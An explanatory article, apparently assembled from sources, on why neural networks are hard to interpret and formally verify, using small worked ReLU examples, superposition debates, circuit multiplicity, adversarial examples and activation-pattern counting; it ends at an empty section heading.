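# Interpreting and verifying neural networks, and why engineers and mathematicians resisted opaque models

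## What a neural network computes, and what interpreting and verifying it mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. People use networks to recognise images, translate text, steer vehicles and support medical diagnosis. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the network's output for a given input, but can seldom tell from them why the network returns that output or how it will behave across inputs nobody has tried. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour in terms people can follow, while researchers in formal verification try to prove mathematical statements about it. Some mathematicians, signal-processing researchers and safety engineers were reluctant to accept networks that had neither an explanation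 nor a proof.

### Units, weights and layers

Each unit, or neuron, in a network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A very common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. For example, suppose a ReLU unit has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 1. If it receives 3 and 4, the total is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 and the unit returns 3. If it receives 1 and 5, the total is 2 − 5 + 1 = −2 and the unit returns 0.

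Units sit in layers. The input layer holds the raw numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and each later layer takes in the outputs of the layer before it. Layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes a layer's computation in two steps, a weighted sum for every unit and then the nonlinear function applied to each sum separately. Without the second step, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. A network of weighted sums and ReLUs can approximate any continuous function (Albarghouthi, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021). Such a network is also piecewise linear, meaning that its inputs fall into regions, and within each region the output follows a linear formula.

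Many networks perform classification, the task of assigning an input to one of a fixed set of categories. Such a network has one output per category, and the category with the largest output is the answer. A last step called softmax often turns the outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that people can read them as probabilities. It replaces each output y with e^y, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. For example, outputs of 2 and 0 become about 0.88 and 0.12. Softmax keeps the outputs in the same order, so it doesn't change the answer.

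### Training

Engineers choose the layout of a network, and training sets the weights. A glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines training as the stage in which a model learns parameters that minimise its error, as measured by an objective function on training data. Training usually uses gradient descent.

A model with a single weight w illustrates how training works. Its output is w times x, and the training example has x = 2 and a correct output of 3. If w starts at 0.5, the output is 1 and the squared error is 4. The rate at which the squared error changes with w is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so a slightly larger w would reduce the error. The computer multiplies this rate by a small number, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from w, which gives 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The output becomes 2.6 and the squared error falls to 0.16. In a full-sized network,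 the computer calculates the corresponding rate for every weight, adjusts all the weights, and repeats this over many examples.

A gradient is a list of such rates. In work on interpretation, the word usually refers instead to the rates at which an output changes as each input changes slightly, with the weights held fixed. Gradient descent lowers the error on the training examples, but it does not favour weights that a person could understand, and it gives no guarantee about inputs between the examples.

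### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Each hidden unit gives both inputs a weight of 1. The bias is 0 in the first unit and −1 in the second. The output is the first unit's value minus the second's, with no ReLU at the end.

| Input (x1, x2) | x1 + x2 | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
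|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

We can check all the other inputs at once using the sum s = x1 + x2, which lies between 0 and 2. When s is at most 1, the second unit returns 0 and the output is s. When s is greater than 1, the output is s − (s − 1) = 1. The network therefore returns the smaller of 1 and x1 + x2.

This network is transparent in the strictest sense that Lipton (2016) describes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*: a person can work through every calculation from the input and the weights in a reasonable time. Lipton adds that a model's type does not determine whether it is transparent, since a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

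People who ask for an understandable network may want an explanation of one output, an explanation of the whole model, or a proof that the outputs stay within some limit. Researchers don't name these requests consistently. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use "explainability" for the reasons behind a particular prediction and note that "interpretability" more often refers to how the model works, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the two words interchangeably.

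### Explaining one output

Suppose someone asks why f returns 1 at (1, 1). A correct answer is that the inputs add up to at least 1, but often the person wants to know which input was responsible, and that is harder to answer even for f. Changing either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input is enough to produce it, while changing both brings the output down to 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a two-input network with the same behaviour to show that changing one input at a time can understate its importance. Any single number for how much x1 mattered depends on what the input is compared with.

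A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) describes such explanations as typically local, meaning that they cover one prediction and perhaps the model's behaviour on similar inputs. They can be useful even if they don't explain how the model works internally. Lipton gives the example of a diagnostic model that shows a doctor similar past cases, which may inform the doctor's decision.

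### Explaining the whole model

The network f adds its inputs and caps the sum at 1. That sentence is a global explanation of f because it holds for every input. Small decision trees also have short global explanations. For a network with millions of weights, any explanation short enough to read must leave something out, and the reader needs some way of knowing whether what is left in is true of the network.

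Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. The claim that f returns the larger of its two inputs is simple and gives the right output at all four corners of the input square, but it is wrong at (0.5, 0.5), where f returns 1 instead of 0.5. Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

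An account of a network can predict every output correctly without faithfully describing the calculation. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) has one hidden unit where f has two, yet it agrees with f everywhere on the input square. An account of f as "start from 1 and subtract any shortfall" would therefore predict every output correctly, but it describes the second network, not f. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations assumed that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. These two networks fit that assumption badly, unless "reasoning" means only the relation between inputs and outputs.

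Jacovi and Goldberg wrote when researchers had no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. They argued for measuring it by degree, since an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers still assess faithfulness through indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

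### Proving a property

A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. Albarghouthi writes it in two parts, a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. For the small network, one specification reads:

- Precondition: x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1.
- Postcondition: f(x1, x2) is at most 1.

Formal verification means either proving that a specification holds for every input in the stated set or finding a counterexample, which is an input that violates it. Here, the proof starts with the first hidden unit, which returns s because s is never negative. The second returns at least s − 1, because ReLU never returns less than its input. The output is therefore at most s − (s − 1) = 1. If the postcondition had set the limit at 0.9, the input (1, 0) would be a counterexample.

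*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that networks are open to this kind of argument because, like ordinary programs, they follow a precise sequence of instructions. Albarghouthi and some others in the field think that choosing the right property to prove, called the specification, is harder than verifying it. A mathematician can prove that a program for computing factorials always gives the correct output, but no comparable proof exists for a network that recognises cats, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "picture of a cat". Engineers therefore specify narrower properties. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, the classification of a handwritten digit must stay the same if no pixel's brightness changes by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, a robot's controller must never output "right" when there is an obstacle to the right.

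Specifications of this kind concern only a network's inputs and outputs. A network that always returned 0 would also satisfy "the output never exceeds 1". The proof above establishes a property of f without showing that f adds its inputs. Likewise, an engineer could have a sound proof about a large network whose workings nobody understands.

### How testing differs from proof

A test runs the network on one input and checks the result. Someone who tests f at the four corners of the input square gets 0, 1, 1 and 1, all within the limit. Now take a slightly different network:

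g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 × ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5)

It gives the same four outputs at the corners, but at (0.75, 0.75) it returns 1.5. A network can therefore pass those four tests and still break the limit. A finer grid can catch more violations, but it can still miss some. Testing both inputs in steps of 0.01 takes 10,201 runs, yet three extra hidden units could add a tall spike to f only where x1 + x2 lies between 1.502 and 1.508. All 10,201 tests would miss the spike because every sum on the grid is a multiple of 0.01.

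Edsger Dijkstra argued in the lecture *On the reliability of programs* that testing a conventional program can reveal faults but can never show that there are none. A machine at Dijkstra's university multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers, which allows 2^54 different multiplications. At 2^14 multiplications a second, trying each of them once would take about 30,000 years. Images allow far more possibilities, since even a small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible levels for each pixel, has about 10^1888 possible versions.

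Testing supports a weaker claim. If 1,000 inputs drawn at random from the conditions of use produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate in those conditions is below about 0.3%. That may be enough for software that organizes photos, but it is less reassuring where one failure could kill someone or where an attacker can choose the input.

Dijkstra thought that anyone who treats a mechanism as a black box can only test it, and that a proof has to use its internal structure. His black box is a device with a sealed interior, whereas an opaque network's weights may be fully visible. A proof can use those weights as numbers even when no one can say what they represent, as the proof about f did.

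### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the network gives a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) illustrates this with two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person, though the network labels only one of them "Panda". Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph of a traffic light that the network classifies as red until a single pixel is turned green, after which it classifies the light as green.

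The small network can serve as a classifier that labels an input "high" when the output is above 0.5 and "low" otherwise. Suppose the correct label for (0.26, 0.26) is "high". Lowering each input by 0.02 brings the sum to 0.48 and changes the label to "low". Under Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition, this is an adversarial example if the specification permits changes of that size. The definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the correct label, which is reasonable for two indistinguishable photographs but less obvious for two numbers near a threshold. The label at (0.8, 0.8) is much harder to change, since each input would have to fall by 0.55 before the output dropped to 0.5.

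Daniely and Mehalel proved that such inputs also exist, with high probability, in untrained convolutional networks (a type common in image recognition) with random weights. For an input of d numbers, the change needed is on the order of the input's Euclidean length divided by the square root of d. Ignoring constants, that is about one twenty-eighth of the length for a 784-pixel image. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and a smooth nonlinear function, which excludes ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would extend to it.

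### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and reports a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". It is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample.

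Definitions of soundness differ slightly. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. An answer of "unknown" from an incomplete verifier is not evidence of a fault, because the property may be true even if the verifier cannot prove it. In principle, a complete verifier never returns "unknown", but its running time can grow steeply with the size of the network.

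A valid proof applies only to the network it describes. Verifiers commonly analyse an idealised version that computes with full precision, while the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds its numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits this discrepancy to make every sound verifier known to its authors produce wrong results. A guarantee about the deployed system therefore has to cover its arithmetic.

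## Why a trained network is hard to interpret

The proof about f needed only the network's weights, but weights are less useful for explaining the network. Individual weights have no fixed meaning, a unit may respond to several unrelated things, and more than one explanation can fit the same network.

### Different weights, same function

We can swap the two hidden units of f, along with their weights and biases, without changing the output, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. We can also change the sizes of the weights. Suppose we double the second unit's input weights and bias, so that it computes ReLU(2x1 + 2x2 − 2), and halve its output weight from −1 to −0.5. At (1, 1) the unit now returns 2 instead of 1, but the network still subtracts 1 and returns 1.

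Any positive factor α works in place of 2, because ReLU(αz) = α × ReLU(z). S-shaped functions such as tanh lack this property, so units that use them can be reordered but not rescaled this way. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), a layer of n hidden units has n! orderings and n independent scale factors. Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings.

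Some ReLU networks allow further changes, known as *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023). For example, four units can compute x1 + x2 in either of these ways:

- ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)
- ReLU(2x1) − ReLU(−2x1) + ReLU(x2 − x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

No reordering or rescaling turns the first formula into the second. Mathematicians have classified such cases for networks with one hidden layer, where they are exceptions, but *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports no general description for deeper ReLU networks.

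The size of a single weight is therefore a poor guide to what a network does. A simple way to deal with reordering and rescaling is to look at quantities that they don't change. In f, for example, the second unit's input weight times its output weight is −1 before and after the doubling. Comparing two separately trained networks takes more work, because one first has to work out which units correspond.

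### Several concepts in one unit

Researchers who examined image-recognition networks found many units that did not seem to stand for one recognisable thing, which makes the networks harder to interpret. One unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

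The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers, u and v, either of which may be negative, and the network has to keep track of three concepts. It can represent them as three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

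When several concepts are present, the layer adds their arrows. To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies u and v by the two numbers in that concept's arrow and adds the results.

| Concepts present | (u, v) | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

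A ReLU turns the negative scores into 0, so the network recovers any single concept exactly. If A and B occur together, each gets only half its proper score, and if all three occur together, the result is the same as if none had. The scheme therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together.

Someone who studied v alone would find that it rises with B and falls with C, even if B and C are unrelated. If we turned all three arrows by the same angle, every score would stay the same, but u and v would mix the concepts in different proportions. If networks work this way, we learn almost nothing from knowing which concepts share a unit, and researchers have to estimate the arrows instead. They often do this by training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's numbers as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

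### Evidence that single units are readable

In 2026 several researchers disputed this picture. Most of their evidence comes from language models, networks that continue a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own units give as sparse a description of its computation as sparse autoencoders do.

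Nick Cammarata made the broadest claim in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. Units in the language model Qwen3-32B can return negative values, so Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each unit separately. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new percentages depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing.

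Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer had contained almost no readable units. With later improvements to the layout, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Units in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one car unit for many kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that lack of room forces unrelated concepts together, because the smallest versions would then have been the most tangled. Cammarata now thinks the unit that responded to cats and cars detected a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

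A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes more detailed tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of unit outputs to zero at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each unit. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that activated the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because a description as loose as "American geography" would often be enough to pick out passages about Colorado. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

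In a related paper that Anthropic published in November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a unit and what the unit adds to the model's output. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the unit makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They still found that facts were spread over many units. They usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, though those units generally represented related concepts.

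These findings weaken the claim that single units are meaningless, but being able to read individual units does not make the whole model readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Someone tracing one prediction through the largest model would have far more descriptions to read, even if every one were correct. Other critics went further. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of top models' inner workings at less than 0.01%.

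Superposition may also occur in one part of a model but not another. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer reads from a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the hidden units do, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, the example with three arrows describes the residual stream better than it describes the hidden units.

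Even there it may be too simple, because in the example a longer arrow for A can only mean more of A. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a list of numbers that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its internal values at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two such lists that each steered the model towards a task of their own, but steered it towards an unrelated task when added together. So a direction inside a network, like a unit, need not have a single meaning.

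### Several accounts of one network

Even if researchers could read every unit, they might still disagree about how the units work together. In *Interpreting Deep Learning*, Charles (2018) compared theories of deep networks to the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in an ink blot. Charles listed more than twenty lines of interpretation and analysis and noticed that they tended to reflect the training of the researchers behind them. Physicists found physics in the networks, and specialists in wavelets and sparse signals found wavelets and sparse signals.

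Each interpretation can have real mathematics behind it. For example, one standard algorithm for describing an image with as few components as possible repeatedly takes a weighted sum and then applies a fixed nonlinear function. A network layer does the same, so a mathematician can treat each round as a layer. This shows that a network with suitable weights would run the algorithm, but it doesn't show that a trained network does.

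Charles accepted that a method can have multiple interpretations. Engineers can derive the Kalman filter, which tracks a changing quantity, in at least three ways. They completely understand what the filter does, so they can check each derivation against it, but they had no comparable way to check interpretations of deep networks.

The problem affects explanations of a single trained network as well as general theories of deep networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A person could compute XOR as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods differ only in their intermediate steps.

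Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can do the task alone. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit fitted 535.8 assignments of logical operations to its units. The researchers then took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for matching internal values. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. In further experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer interpretations. The team acknowledges that language models may behave differently from such small networks.

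Later results suggest that the problem persists in larger networks. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on a task in which it must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. They found one circuit, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, and each got every answer right. Removing either circuit from the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing. A researcher who had found only one circuit could easily have concluded that it was the model's only way of doing the task.

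Circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models on a token-copying task, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The connections differed, but circuits found with one group of tokens worked on the others, and swapping internal values between groups did not disrupt the task. To check that their method could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, and it did detect the difference. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, found that its circuits were not interchangeable. Different connections are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms, and researchers have to test for each separately.

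Experiments that switch units off have a similar weakness. Goodfire researchers removed 18 units from Qwen3-32B and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz ran related tests on smaller models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), choosing 12 units for each question and trying all 4,096 subsets. The full group changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no unit in common could each change it alone.

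Yavuz also found 12 units in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 units' values with those from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing. The model needed a nearly constant signal from these units, and Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information about the particular city. The usual comparison with random units would not have revealed this.

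Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be good enough if it helps people predict or control a model. An engineer who wants to change one answer may need only one circuit that works. An auditor checking that a model can no longer do something has a harder task, because a second circuit may still do it after the first is removed.

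### Different meanings of "interpretable"

People who agree on all these facts may still disagree about whether a model is interpretable. Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and the network f has at least two of them. It is simulatable, because a person can work through the whole calculation. It is also decomposable, which means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The first unit holds the sum of the inputs, and the second holds the excess of that sum over 1.

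Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which is a weighted sum of its inputs, converges to a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks in general. Even for f, training could end with the hidden units in either order and at any scale. A network can therefore be easy to read after training even if nobody could have predicted its weights.

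Linear models don't always meet the other two standards, despite their reputation for being interpretable. With thousands of inputs, nobody can take in the whole model at once. Engineers may also have to construct complicated inputs to make a linear model as accurate as a deep network, and weights on inputs that nobody understands explain little. Even the weight on a familiar input can be misleading. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity.

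The 2026 work on single units mainly advances decomposability. Even with a short description of every unit in Qwen3-32B, no one could work through the model's calculations by hand or predict what a new training run would produce. Because a model can be interpretable in one sense and not another, Lipton asks researchers to say which sense they mean when they use the word.

Lipton argues that designers of post-hoc explanations should state a clear objective and show that their explanations meet it. Users' approval is a poor objective because a method tuned to win it may learn to produce plausible but misleading explanations. People also give such explanations. Lipton cites reports that admissions decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

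## Why a trained network is hard to verify

Engineers can prove a property of a network without understanding how the network works, but for many tasks nobody can write down the property it should have. Even when the property is precise, the number of cases to check can double with each added unit.

### The missing specification

A car's camera system may use a neural network to recognise pedestrians. Nobody can define which arrays of pixel brightnesses show a pedestrian, so engineers train a network instead of programming a rule. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues argue that conventional systems can reach very high reliability because their engineers have specifications, and that machine learning models are unlikely to match that reliability. Training examples partly replace a specification,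 but they give the right answer only for the images in the training set.

Some networks have inputs with plain physical meanings, such as speed and course. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified prototype networks of this kind, designed to avoid collisions between aircraft. The condition that the other aircraft is at least a certain distance away is an inequality on the inputs, so the team could require the network to report no conflict whenever that inequality holds. The inputs to an image network are pixel brightnesses, and no comparable inequality on them picks out pedestrians.

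For image networks, researchers usually prove a substitute called local robustness, which means that no change of at most ε to each pixel alters the label. Let N_j(x) be the network's output for category j, and let c be the category with the largest output at the image x. The specification for a changed image x′ is then:

- Precondition: |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i.
- Postcondition: N_c(x′) > N_j(x′) for every category j other than c.

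In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) write a postcondition as a single number that must be positive. Here that number is N_c(x′) minus the largest of the other outputs, and the verifier must check whether it can be zero or negative.

For the high/low classifier based on f, the property holds at (0.8, 0.8) for any ε below 0.55, but at (0.26, 0.26) only for ε below 0.01. The limit shrinks towards zero as inputs approach the threshold. No single positive ε works everywhere, because any input on the border between two labels has neighbours with each label. Katz and colleagues found the same variation in a collision-avoidance network. One input kept its label under every change of up to 0.1, while another changed label under a change of no more than 0.05. They concluded that engineers would have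 to set acceptable limits separately for different inputs.

Local robustness does not require the label to be correct. A network that labels every image "empty road" is robust at every image and for every ε. If a network misses a pedestrian in a photograph, a proof of robustness at that photograph shows only that the network also misses the pedestrian in every slightly altered copy.

It also leaves out nearly all other images. For a 784-pixel image with brightness between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.1 covers at most 0.2^784 of the space of possible images, or about 10^−548. Most of that space is meaningless noise, but a second photograph of the same street would normally fall outside the covered region too. A small camera movement shifts every edge in the picture, and pixels along an edge can change by far more than 0.1.

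A global version does not require choosing particular images. Katz and colleagues ran two copies of a network side by side and tried to prove that whenever their inputs differ by at most ε, their outputs differ by at most a fixed amount. For f that amount is 2ε, since changing each input by ε changes the sum by at most 2ε. But the second copy doubles the number of units, and the inputs can lie anywhere, so the team managed such proofs only for small networks.

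Specifications are even harder to write for networks that generate text or pictures. A verifier could try to prove that similar prompts produce similar outputs, but someone would first have to define "similar" for whole paragraphs. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues suggest other properties in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, such as not plagiarising existing work, but these are no easier to put into a formula.

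### Adversarial examples and the limits of testing

An engineer could instead specify an acceptable error rate and estimate it by testing. Bensalem and colleagues define this rate as the total probability, in the conditions of use, of the inputs the network gets wrong. An input that almost never occurs by chance adds almost nothing to this total, so a network can have a very low error rate and still fail on an altered copy of nearly every image it gets right.

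In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that imperceptible changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. Researchers had generally assumed that a network which recognised an image would also recognise copies altered this slightly. The team took a correctly classified image x and a wrong label l, then looked for the smallest change r that would make the network label x + r as l while keeping every pixel within its normal range.

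Finding the smallest change exactly is hard, so they approximated it. They minimised c times the size of r plus the network's error when l counts as the correct answer. They adjusted c, which sets the balance between a small change and a successful one, until the network returned l. The calculation resembles training, except that it adjusts the pixels instead of the weights.

The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. In AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network of the time, an average change of about 0.0065 per pixel was enough, and the network labeled all the altered examples they printed "ostrich". They also ran tests with handwritten digits. The following figures are for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, which misclassified none of its training images and 1.64% of new ones. Sizes are root-mean-square changes per pixel, on a brightness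 scale from 0 to 1.

| Change to the training images | Typical size | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised against this network | 0.058 | 100% |
| Optimised against a larger network | 0.065 | 20.3% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 0% |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 5% |

Random noise almost twice as large as the optimised change caused no errors. A tester who added noise to thousands of digits could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that the network was robust. The second row is important in practice because an attacker may not need access to the target network. Szegedy and colleagues found that some adversarial examples worked on networks trained on an entirely separate set of images.

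*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples mainly to networks' linear behaviour, whereas earlier explanations blamed their nonlinearity. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with every weight either 0.1 or −0.1. If we raise each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower each of the others by 0.01, every change increases the sum, which rises by 784 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.784. If we choose the directions at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by only about 0.028. The ratio between these two effects grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so random tests become less informative as images get larger.

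Szegedy and colleagues also trained networks on adversarial examples. A small digit-recognition network that was continually given new ones reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. An optimised search is a much better test than random noise, but it can't replace a proof, because an approximate search may miss an adversarial example that exists.

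### Why code coverage is uninformative

Software engineers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests run. Coverage is useful in a conventional program because an untested branch may handle a special case, such as an empty file or a failed sensor.

A trained network's program multiplies, adds and applies ReLU in the same order for every input, so one test can run every statement. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, which the program reads as data, and statement coverage doesn't measure those.

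Researchers have adapted coverage to networks, for instance by counting the units that the tests switch on. Tests with full coverage can still miss a violation, as they do for the network g from the first section, which is ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 × ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) and has a limit of 1 on its output. At (0, 0) both units return 0, at (1, 0) only the first is on, and at (1, 1) both are. These three tests switch each unit on and off, and even produce every combination that g allows. All three outputs are within the limit. Yet g returns 1.5 at (0.75, 0.75), where only the first unit is on, as at (1, 0).

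Bensalem and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt. A variable in ordinary code usually has a meaning that its programmer intended, but a unit has no such clear meaning. Coverage measures borrowed from software testing may therefore be unrelated to the property an engineer wants to check. This argument rests on how the measures work rather than on experiments, but g is enough to show that complete coverage does not guarantee safety.

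### On/off patterns

A proof has to account for every input between the tests. Piecewise linearity makes this possible, because once we know which ReLU units are on, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. Writing s for x1 + x2, the patterns of f are:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | s = 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 < s ≤ 1 | s |
| On | On | s > 1 | 1 |
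| Off | On | None | None |

To prove that f never exceeds 1, a verifier can find the largest output for each pattern. Each calculation is a linear program, which means maximising a linear formula subject to linear inequalities. Computers solve linear programs efficiently, even with many variables. Here the largest values are 0, 1 and 1.

A ReLU unit is either active or inactive, so two units have four conceivable activation patterns and n units have 2^n. Each of the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified has 300 ReLU units, and so about 2 × 10^90 conceivable patterns. A computer that checked a billion patterns every second would need about 6 × 10^73 years to check them all.

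Many patterns may be impossible, as the one in the last row of the table is for f. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 300 units, each unit switches along a straight line in the input plane. Since 300 lines divide a plane into at most 45,151 regions, the network has at most that many patterns. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units each, the number of regions grows no faster than n^(hd), up to a constant factor. This bound helps little with images, where d is the number of pixels. If a network has a single hidden layer of n units and at least n inputs, all 2^n patterns can occur.

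Small regions are often easier to verify. If each input to f stays within 0.1 of 0.8, the sum lies between 1.4 and 1.8, so both units stay on and there is only one linear formula to check. As ε grows, more units can switch within the region and the number of cases rises. This is one reason verifiers do best with very small changes.

### Why verification is NP-complete

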